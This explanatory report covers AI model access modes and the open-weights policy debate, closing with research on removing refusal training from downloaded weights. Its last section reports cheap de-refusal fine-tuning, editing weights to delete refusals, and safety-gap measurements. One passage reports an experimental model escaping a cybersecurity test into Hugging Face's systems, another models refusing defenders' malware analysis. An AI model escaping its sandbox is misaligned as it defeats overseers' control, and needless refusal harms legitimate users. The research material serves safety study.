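# API access, fine-tuning and open weights: the safety tradeoffs of how AI models are shared

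## The ways a model can be shared and what the developer still controls in each

After training a capable model, an AI developer can keep it on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, let customers retrain it there, or publish the model's files for anyone to download. There are several arrangements between fully "open" and fully "closed", although public debate often treats these as the only two choices. The decision affects who benefits from the model and what the developer can still do if someone misuses it.

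### Weights, fine-tuning and the path of a request

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections from each layer to the next. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the first stage, pre-training. Developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The finished weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone who has a copy of those files, the code to run them and a large enough computer can run the model.

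Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Because it adjusts existing weights, it needs far less data and computing than pre-training; some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. A hospital might use it to adapt a general model to radiological images. Developers use it to shape behaviour, including through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Further fine-tuning can weaken these refusals because they are a pattern in the weights, and safeguards are much easier to remove once someone has the model's weights.

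Most people use a model without access to its weights, either through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, or through a chat application built on one. The user's text goes to the provider's servers with an account identifier. Software there can check that the account is in good standing and within its quota, then pass the text to a classifier, a separate program that screens it for signs of misuse. If the request gets through, the model produces an answer. The provider can screen this too, and the user receives only the text.

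Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When they detect such a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to look for attacks spread across many requests.

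### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Some safeguards are part of the weights, such as refusal training and the removal of dangerous knowledge. Developers remove knowledge by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or by trying afterwards to make the model "unlearn" it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cut hacking data before it released that model's weights. Every copy of the weights keeps these safeguards, at least until someone alters it.

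Other safeguards, such as classifiers, logs, rate limits, identity checks and account bans, are separate from the model and depend on the provider's machines and staff. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, which is useful to a company that wants to run the model responsibly. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to the model itself can trivially switch such tools off.

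The surrounding safeguards also make finer distinctions. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of a developer that does not want people using its language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medicine from the training data, which would spoil the model for every medical purpose, or it could vet users and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. The paper calls the first kind of measure a "software-level" control and the second a "procedural" one. Procedural controls can distinguish a security team from a criminal who sends the same question, and the provider can revise them without retraining the model. However, they depend on the provider noticing how people use the model, which monitoring only partly achieves.

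### Four access modes

Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for offering controlled use of a model instead of handing over a copy. The reasoning is that a model is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use, and that a cloud service can provide the tool while withholding the information. Withholding only part of the information does not achieve the same thing. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output, once published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it at all or found substitute code online and had the complete model. Shevlane therefore argues that rules on use need to be backed by controls that stop users from modifying or reproducing the model to escape the rules.

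*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open access makes outside audits and community research easier but makes risk harder to control. Bengio and colleagues use a similar list but leave out staged release, which is more a timetable than a kind of access, and add a separate level for fine-tuning through an API. Four modes matter most for the most capable models.

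**Vetted access** is API access to a more capable or less restricted model, limited to users the provider has checked. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone; organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme for cybersecurity, Daybreak, with two tiers above the standard service. Applicants may have to provide information about their identity, organisation and planned defensive work. Individuals can apply for the Blue tier, but only businesses and other organisations can apply for Red. After approval, an administrator must enable the setting, and the model then refuses fewer requests but can still refuse some. Customers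 may not pass their access on to others, and a contract or purchase does not guarantee access.

**General API access** is open to anyone who signs up and accepts the provider's terms, with all safeguards in place. It is enough for most ordinary use and much research. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined 137 papers that used closed models and found that the researchers almost exclusively sent prompts and studied the answers. Even this work depends on the provider, because findings based on an old version can't be replicated once the provider retires it.

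**Hosted fine-tuning** lets a customer send training examples to the provider, which trains the model on its own servers and lets the customer use the result without releasing the weights. Shevlane anticipated this in 2022 and imagined developers vetting each proposed modification. Providers have offered only a narrow form of it. Miller and colleagues describe API fine-tuning as too limited for much research, and most of the studies they read that involved fine-tuning needed the weights. OpenAI has since moved to end its self-serve version. Hosted fine-tuning is awkward for safety because customers can change the model itself, leaving the provider in control of only the systems around it.

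**Open weights** are weights published for download. For example, Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). People who download a model can run it offline, retrain it without asking and look at its internal workings. Miller and colleagues sorted the research uses of language models into eight kinds, five of which are impossible without the weights: continuing a model's pre-training, compressing it, combining it with other models, measuring how it performs on different hardware, and modifying its structure. Fine-tuning and studying a model's internals also mostly require the weights, while prompting does not.

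Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. In software, open source means that people can study, change and share the code with few restrictions. Miller and colleagues count a model as open source only if its weights and code are openly available, its training data is adequately documented and its licence is permissive. Many published models fall short. Meta's Llama models, for instance, came with code for running them but not for training them, and with a restrictive licence. The difference matters a great deal to scientists who want to reproduce the training or trace a bias to its source, but much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

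### Who can do what

The table lists who is able to take each action under each mode. "Provider" means the company running the model, usually its developer.

| Access mode | See use | Block a request | Ban a user | Repair a flaw | Withdraw the model | Modify it | Inspect its internals | Keep data private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Provider | Provider, with some filters relaxed | Provider | Provider, for all users at once | Provider | Provider | Provider; outsiders only as it allows | Requests reach the provider, which may store them |
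| General API access | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, for all users at once | Provider | Provider | Provider; outsiders only as it allows | Requests reach the provider, which may store them |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Provider, including the training data | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Customer, within the provider's limits | Provider; outsiders only as it allows | Requests and training data both reach the provider |
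| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | A host, on its own service only | Anyone, but only in their own copy | Nobody | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Anyone with the hardware and skill | The user, when running it locally |

Developers lose the most control in the step from hosted fine-tuning to open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the developer of a closed model can update filters, revoke access, watch for patterns of misuse or shut the system down, and can do none of these once the weights are open. The closed modes differ less from one another, mainly in how much the provider trusts a given customer.

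The last three columns show the opposite pattern. A clinic that must keep patient records on its own premises, or an office without a reliable connection, may be unable to use an API, however well its provider behaves. Each cell marked "Provider" also represents a decision that a private company makes about other people. Shevlane acknowledged that structured access could be criticised for centralising power in AI developers, but replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for who gets access to what.

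### Release in one direction

A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time, but cannot undo the release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this as one of the defining features of open-weight risk. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open models.

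A developer cannot turn off a downloaded copy of a model, because the copy is complete and runs without any contact with the developer. Casper and colleagues describe two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it released that August and that was later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. Hosting sites can also take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers. Removal does little to stop a determined person, who can look for a copy that someone else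 has saved or uploaded again.

One response is to start closed and open up in steps. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms as it went. Waiting like this is useful if the developer learns from it and the weights don't leak in the meantime. Stability AI planned a similar sequence for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, with hosted access first and the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked after 12 days. Closed models can also be stolen, after which the developer can no longer recall them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

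### Hosted copies and the cost of hardware

Many people use open-weight models through a website or an API, as they would a closed model, because a company other than the developer has downloaded the weights and sells access. That company sees the requests and can filter them or ban customers. But a customer it turns away can try a less careful host, or rent computers and run the model alone.

Running an open-weight model independently can be expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, the same as weights). At the usual precision, each takes up two bytes, so the files total about 5.6 terabytes. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces that to about 1.4 terabytes, still too large for practically any single consumer machine, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese technology site IThome. Most of the open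 models in the research that Miller and colleagues surveyed had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, at most one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and were small enough for one graphics processor or a small cluster.

*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which also depends on having the resources and skills to use it. Tse and colleagues infer that the risk of misuse of the largest open models is, for now, concentrated among well-resourced actors, since serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The same requirements also limit beneficial uses, such as a university group studying a model's internals or a small company adapting it to a language the developer ignored.

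## Three views on how the most capable models should be shared

In mid-2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose performance came close to that of the best American ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), its debut prompted an open letter from American technology companies urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The letter appeared on 24 July, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. On 31 July Thinking Machines Lab, led by Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, set out a position between the two.

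All three sides accept that a developer cannot recall published weights, and all want models without dangerous capabilities to be open. They disagree about who must show what before a developer releases the weights of one of the few models at or near the frontier of capability.

### Keep dangerous capabilities behind a monitored interface

Amodei's statement, which Anthropic published on its website, contains this argument about misuse:

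1. Powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, and may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act in ways their developers did not intend.
2. Open weights may increase this danger, because it is very hard to put safeguards on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them.
3. In some fields, biology above all, a capable model may help attackers more than defenders.
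4. Therefore all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release.

Amodei wants tests to determine whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. He does not go as far as saying that the most capable models must stay closed. On this view, a model should be offered through a monitored interface if it would be too dangerous to release for download but acceptable with a provider's classifiers, logs and account bans.

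He also wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He objected to a proposed US ban on Chinese models because it would stop legitimate American businesses from using them, and those businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks.

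Amodei's first concern, ahead of misuse, is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Open release has little effect on that danger, since the worst model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives to its army. To address it, he proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation.

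Much of the argument depends on the third premise. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. He presents this as a possibility to test. But a pre-release test measures what a model can do. It could show that the model gives attackers significant help without showing how well a country would cope, which depends on vaccine factories, hospitals and public health agencies.

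Toh and Jain (2026), writing for the SAFE AI Foundation, reach a firmer conclusion in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They argue that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase, and they propose three tiers.

| Tier | Intended users | Capability | Conditions of access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Students, teachers, the public | Deliberately limited | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
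| AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers, businesses | Substantial, but below the frontier | Registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations | At or near the frontier | Vetting, logging and the possibility of revocation | Not available for public download |

Four measures determine a system's tier: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of error in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The system gets the highest tier that any one of them indicates. A model with middling test scores could therefore move towards the top tier because it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. A developer cannot lower the tier by declaring that the model is for education. Toh and Jain would have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute,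 make the decision.

Their main reason for withholding frontier weights is that a safety evaluation covers only the version tested. After publication, other people fine-tune the model, merge it with others, compress it and connect it to tools. Each change produces a derivative that nobody has to evaluate before using, and people then modify the derivatives too.

The scheme has two weak points. The first is that the standard "at or near the frontier" moves whenever a better model comes out, while the amount of help a person needs to make a pathogen stays the same. Toh and Jain partly address this by saying that tests for dangerous capabilities should carry the most weight in setting the boundary between the upper two tiers. The second and harder problem is enforcement. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at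 the University of California, Berkeley, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious people once others publish them. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body modelled on the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Companies adopt those standards voluntarily because their products have to work together, but a developer that wants to publish a frontier model has no such reason to comply. Amodei says that testing, too, would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement, which he thinks may be possible for biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them.

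Amodei has said what evidence would change his mind. If rigorous tests showed that a capable open model added little danger, or that a method such as modular training reduced the danger enough, his argument would give no reason to withhold the weights. Modular training confines chosen capabilities to parts of a model that the developer can leave out of the release. Evidence that defenders gain more than attackers would also support release. Toh and Jain are stricter. They would let good results move a system into a lower tier, but no result would justify releasing the weights of a system that stayed in the top tier.

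### Publish the weights unless a release adds substantial risk

People who hold the second view judge a model's release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. For example, a new model that can write a convincing phishing email that tricks someone into giving up a password may add little risk, because earlier models and fluent criminals can write one too. The usual reference for this standard is the 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. Citing this paper, Tse and colleagues explain that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

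Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, carries the names of about 270 companies and other organisations. Together with the marginal-risk standard, it gives the view its usual form:

1. Policymakers should judge a release by the risk it adds.
2. Open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition, and let customers control their own data and keep the value of what they build.
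3. Defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use, and flaws come to light sooner when many people can examine a model.
4. Closed models are not inherently safe. Intruders can breach them, they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates a few single points of failure.
5. Therefore protections should address "real and demonstrated harms", and governments should not prohibit open weights.

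The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that people can alter them in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. They ask for more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no premature restrictions.

An incident in the summer of 2026 supports the third premise. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions made them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code. The company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The case shows that broad safeguards can hinder defenders, although vetted access is meant to address this problem. Amodei disputes the general claim. He thinks it at least as likely that broad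 access will help attackers more than defenders, and that open weights will make safeguards harder to develop.

Others care most about the fourth premise, and more about power than security. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski argues that a company controlling access to the most advanced models can come to see itself as governing the technology as well as building it. He grants that many leaders of these companies are thoughtful and sincere, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of the API use in American companies' working AI products. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, presents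 open weights as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. In *Openness in AI development* (2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena describes initiatives that give people more agency over AI and treats openness as a path to long-term independence.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of the benefits of openness. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code. These benefits are substantial, but neither project needed a frontier model, and Amodei would not restrict either. In the disputed cases, the question is what people gain from having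 the weights of the most capable models if they already have the weights of models a little behind them.

One can also accept the worry about power but reject the conclusion. In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues examined the risks and benefits of open-sourcing highly capable models. According to Toh and Jain's summary, the group recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable systems and proposed staged release and gated access to preserve many of the aims of open source. Scott (2026) criticises the industry letter for a different reason. He argues that a company that publishes weights gives the public access to a corporate product, but gives workers and affected communities no ownership and no meaningful power over how it is made. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research institute, warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open-weight models uncritically replace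 one dependency with another. Having the weights protects users from losing a model they already have, but doesn't guarantee that the developer will publish the next one.

One difficulty with the marginal-risk standard is choosing the baseline. Suppose a closed model can already find serious software flaws, but its provider blocks most harmful requests. An open model with the same skill adds no risk if the baseline is what the closed model can do, but it may add a great deal if the baseline is what an attacker can actually obtain. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with any baseline.

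Small increases also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raised a risk by 5% over the one before, every release would look minor, yet the risk would end up 63% higher. An evaluator who only compares each new model with the previous one will miss this, so Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend as well.

Someone who holds this view should change position if a release gave people significantly more ability to cause serious harm than they already had. An evaluator can estimate this marginal risk before release by comparing the model with the alternatives. The other way is to wait for damage to occur, as the letter's phrase "demonstrated harms" suggests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects to waiting because people may not discover that a model is dangerous until it has been released and misused, when the developer can no longer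 recall it. Estimating the risk beforehand is more defensible, though less certain.

### What researchers gain from the weights

Safety research offers some of the best evidence for openness, because many kinds of study are impossible through an API, as the previous section described. Tse and colleagues list several that bear on safety, including checking a developer's claims against a model's actual behaviour, repeating the developer's experiments, examining the model's internal workings and imitating attackers more realistically than prompts allow. They add that outside scrutiny helps only if someone has the skill to act on the findings.

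Some important results did depend on access to weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) credits direct study of open models with the discovery that refusal training is shallow. Researchers found, for example, that much of its effect is concentrated in the first few words of a model's reply. This complicates both sides' arguments, because it shows that open weights help people discover weaknesses but also that the safeguards in open weights are fragile.

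Access to weights also lets people build defences. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned its own open gpt-oss models into classifiers that apply a written safety policy. Fine-tuning is also useful for testing, because evaluators need to know the upper limit of what a model can do, and a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it.

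Vetted access could provide part of this. Thinking Machines proposes giving approved safety researchers full access to a model's internals under controlled conditions, and compares it to crash-testing cars. Özcan and colleagues suggest basing restricted downloads on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which releases sensitive data only to approved researchers. They also suggest sandboxes, controlled environments where researchers can experiment without receiving the raw weights.

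The drawback is that someone has to choose who gets access. Hanna Foerster, a computer science doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers offer special access for research on defensive security, but that academics who study offensive capabilities have much more trouble getting it. Those academics may be the ones most likely to find a problem that embarrasses the provider. Older open models partly make up for this, because researchers can study them without special access. Mozilla puts the average gap between the best closed and open models at about four months, so these researchers can work with systems not far behind the frontier as long as developers keep publishing them.

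### Widen access in stages as evidence allows

The third view treats openness as a goal that a developer approaches in steps. Thinking Machines reasons that the safety of a release depends on both the model and the conditions it is released into, such as whether organisations have patched their software and can detect attacks. Both can change, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year may be acceptable next year if defences have improved. The company concludes that a developer should choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports.

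It assigns work to each kind of access along the way:

- Early API access for trusted defenders lets them find and repair weaknesses before the public gets the model. Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations early use of its Claude Mythos Preview model.
- Fine-tuning access for vetted defenders lets them adapt the model into tools that detect and block attacks.
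- Full access to the internals for vetted researchers lets them study how the model fails.
- Monitored access for the general public shows what kinds of misuse people attempt while the provider can still intervene.

Thinking Machines may release the weights later, but does not promise to. It acknowledges that defenders learn by using capable models, but that each expansion of access also admits more people who might misuse them. The stages also have to move quickly. If another developer publishes a comparable model within a few months, a slower sequence will have delayed the benefits without delaying much of the harm.

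The last stage provides weaker evidence than it may seem to. Logs from a monitored service show what people tried to do with a filtered model, but when the filter blocks a request, the developer can't tell whether the person could have carried out an attack with the answer. The developer therefore still needs to test the model without its safeguards before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines accepts this, and fine-tuned its open model Inkling to estimate the worst case before releasing the model.

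*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, makes a similar case but gives outside institutions a larger role. They want openness "in proportion to demonstrated safety", rather than decided by ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. They illustrate the present disorder with two decisions from 2025. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 closed and warned that it might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of an updated R1 model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The two companies made opposite decisions about models of similar general ability, with no common standard for judging either. The comparison does not show that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks do not measure weapons-related skill.

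Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity to develop that standard together. They also ask whether some future models will be too capable to release openly in any safe form, which would leave most of the world without access to them. If so, their position would be nearly the same as Amodei's.

Tse and colleagues, of Concordia AI and Z.AI, have written the most detailed version of the staged view. Their framework breaks the decision into four dimensions:

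- Deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including the oversight there. Published weights may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private project that nobody supervises.
- Threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm. It ranges from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, through skilled developers and professional teams, to groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. The groups interact, because an expert team can alter a model once and publish the result for everyone else.
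- Enabling capability is what the model makes possible. For open weights the framework counts the most that a well-resourced group could extract by fine-tuning, whatever the model does as released.
- Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, through secure software, DNA-synthesis screening and public education, among other things.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. The same capability can be acceptable in a hosted model and unacceptable in an open one, because more people can modify the open model and use it in more places. Resilience may also improve after a release, since access to the weights lets defenders build local protections. This lowers the overall risk if the defences spread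 faster than attackers put the new capabilities to use.

The outcome is one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for deliberately altered versions, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, and in the red zone, the developer suspends it. Z.AI staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model, giving vetted security partners access before publishing the weights. Open weights differ most from closed ones in the yellow zone, since identity checks and filters can contain a moderate risk only while the model stays hosted.

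The framework lists what a developer should consider but sets no thresholds. It recommends a "holistic judgment" with no formula, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. Measuring the resilience of "the receiving society" is also a problem, because published weights reach every society at once. A model that a country with strong cyber defences can withstand may overwhelm a country without them. If developers use the least prepared country as the standard, few frontier models will qualify for release, but if they use their own country, others will bear a risk they did not accept.

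Evidence should change this view more easily than the other two, since its central instruction is to follow the evidence. Worst-case tests that show little added capability, or measurable improvements in defence, should move a developer towards publishing. Signs that safeguards fail, or that organisations are not fixing the flaws early users find, should hold it back. But Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence justifies each step, how to treat uncertainty, what should halt the process or how to measure readiness. Until it does, impatient and cautious developers can both say they are following the evidence. The company says it will publish a more detailed framework.

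### Who earns money from each view

Almost everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic charges for access to closed models, so stricter treatment of open models would help companies like it. It was preparing for a stock-market listing when Amodei wrote his statement, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that it was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the industry letter. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, fear that such treatment of open models would lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

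Amodei says he has never aimed to shield American companies from competition, and his proposals only partly fit that accusation. He opposes the ban that would most directly remove Chinese competitors from the American market, and mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's own models. But a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's product as well as national security, because distillation lets a competitor train on the answers of a model that Anthropic paid to develop.

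The letter's signatories have interests of their own. Axios credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with leading the effort. Nvidia sells chips for running models, so it gains when more organisations run their own. The signatories also include Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI, which host open models for paying customers. Many of the others are software companies that buy access to AI and would like to pay less. Kostanyan, who supplied the figure on market concentration, works for Reflection, another signatory.

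Google's and OpenAI's positions are harder to classify. Both signed the letter, although both depend on closed models, and Axios had described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's position two days before the letter appeared. Signing may have required little of them. The signatories ask governments not to restrict open weights but don't commit to publishing any, so a company can sign and still keep its own frontier models closed.

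Thinking Machines gives away Inkling's weights and sells customisation through Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service. The investor Tunguz, in *What does a bare-bones pickup truck have in common*, writes that the weights are free "but the customization charges rent". The programmer Simon Willison describes Inkling as a base for fine-tuning on Tinker. On safety, the company argues that fine-tuning services are a middle option between API access and open weights, with most of the benefits of openness at lower risk. That may well be true, but fine-tuning is also the company's main product. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) pointed out that the company's later models may not be open.

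Z.AI publishes open models and helped write a framework under which developers, including Z.AI, classify their own releases. Chinese developers in general are trying several ways to make money from popular free models. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) considers it uncertain whether these strategies will work in the long term. A company that publishes weights to win customers may stop once it has them, or once it can't afford to continue.

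These interests are a reason to check the factual claims, but they do not show which claims are false. They also affect the second view, because many of its benefits depend on companies continuing to give away models that are very expensive to train.

### The questions that separate the views

Part of the disagreement is about values. No experiment can determine how much risk of an attack is worth accepting to prevent a few companies from controlling an important technology. But each view also relies on factual claims that people can check:

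1. How easily can someone remove the safeguards from downloaded weights by fine-tuning? If it takes little money or skill, tests of a model as released say little about its danger, and every view has to judge the model without its safeguards.
2. Can a developer publish weights that resist such changes? Success here would do more than anything else to reconcile Amodei with the signatories of the letter, because a capable model could then be open without offering its most dangerous skills to everyone.
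3. How much control does a provider keep when customers fine-tune a model on its servers? Thinking Machines treats this as a safer stage before open weights. The stage is worth less if customers can undo safeguards there without the provider noticing.
4. How much misuse does monitoring catch? The case for keeping a model behind an interface is strong only if providers detect a large share of serious misuse and do not turn away too many legitimate users in the process.
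5. How much does an open release add to what people could already do? Supporters of open weights expect the answer to be "little" in most cases. It depends on the baseline, and on the lead time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one.
6. Who benefits in lower-income countries? The argument from shared prosperity assumes that people there can run and adapt the models, or can at least buy cheaper services from someone who does.
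7. Who can withdraw access to a model, and how have they used that power? Amodei counts the ability to withdraw a model as a safeguard. To a hospital or a government that depends on the model, the same ability is a reason to want the weights.

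## How fine-tuning removes safeguards from downloaded weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its refusal training with a few dozen examples and, for all but the largest models, modest computing power. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Using one graphics processor and spending less than $200, they cut its refusal rate to about 1%. Researchers have since measured how much dangerous help such altered models can give and how widely they circulate.

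### Why refusal training is shallow

Refusal training comes after pre-training and uses far less data. It changes how the model responds to certain requests, but the model keeps most of the chemistry, biology and programming knowledge it would use to answer them.

Someone who wants to reverse this training therefore has to change only how the model responds. After fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, a model will answer questions about microbiology that it used to decline. That is too few examples to teach it microbiology, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

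Research on the internals of models supports this conclusion. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an investigation for the publication Transformer, describes a 2024 discovery by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made models much more willing to answer. Some people now use this discovery to remove safeguards by editing the weights directly, with no further training. The finding that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply also helps explain why such training is weak. A model chooses each word based on the words before it, so a small change to the opening can alter the whole answer.

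Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model would be a deeper safeguard, but developers have struggled to make such a safeguard withstand further training.

### Measuring the safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has built software to estimate it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested models from two families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, that ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 51 harmful requests with cooperative answers, and measured two quantities before and after:

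- Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Even when a model would refuse, the software records which of the four choices it rates as most probable.
- Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that a model answers. There were 283 of these for biology, and another AI model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

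Multiplying the two gives the model's effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

On the biology questions, the largest Llama model as released had an accuracy of 0.85 and complied with 3% of dangerous requests, so its effective dangerous capability was 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was still 0.85 but it complied with 80% of the requests, which gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The safety gap is the difference, about 0.65, and comes entirely from the increase in compliance.

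The table gives the biology results for ten of the models, with the products calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Effective dangerous capability, before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
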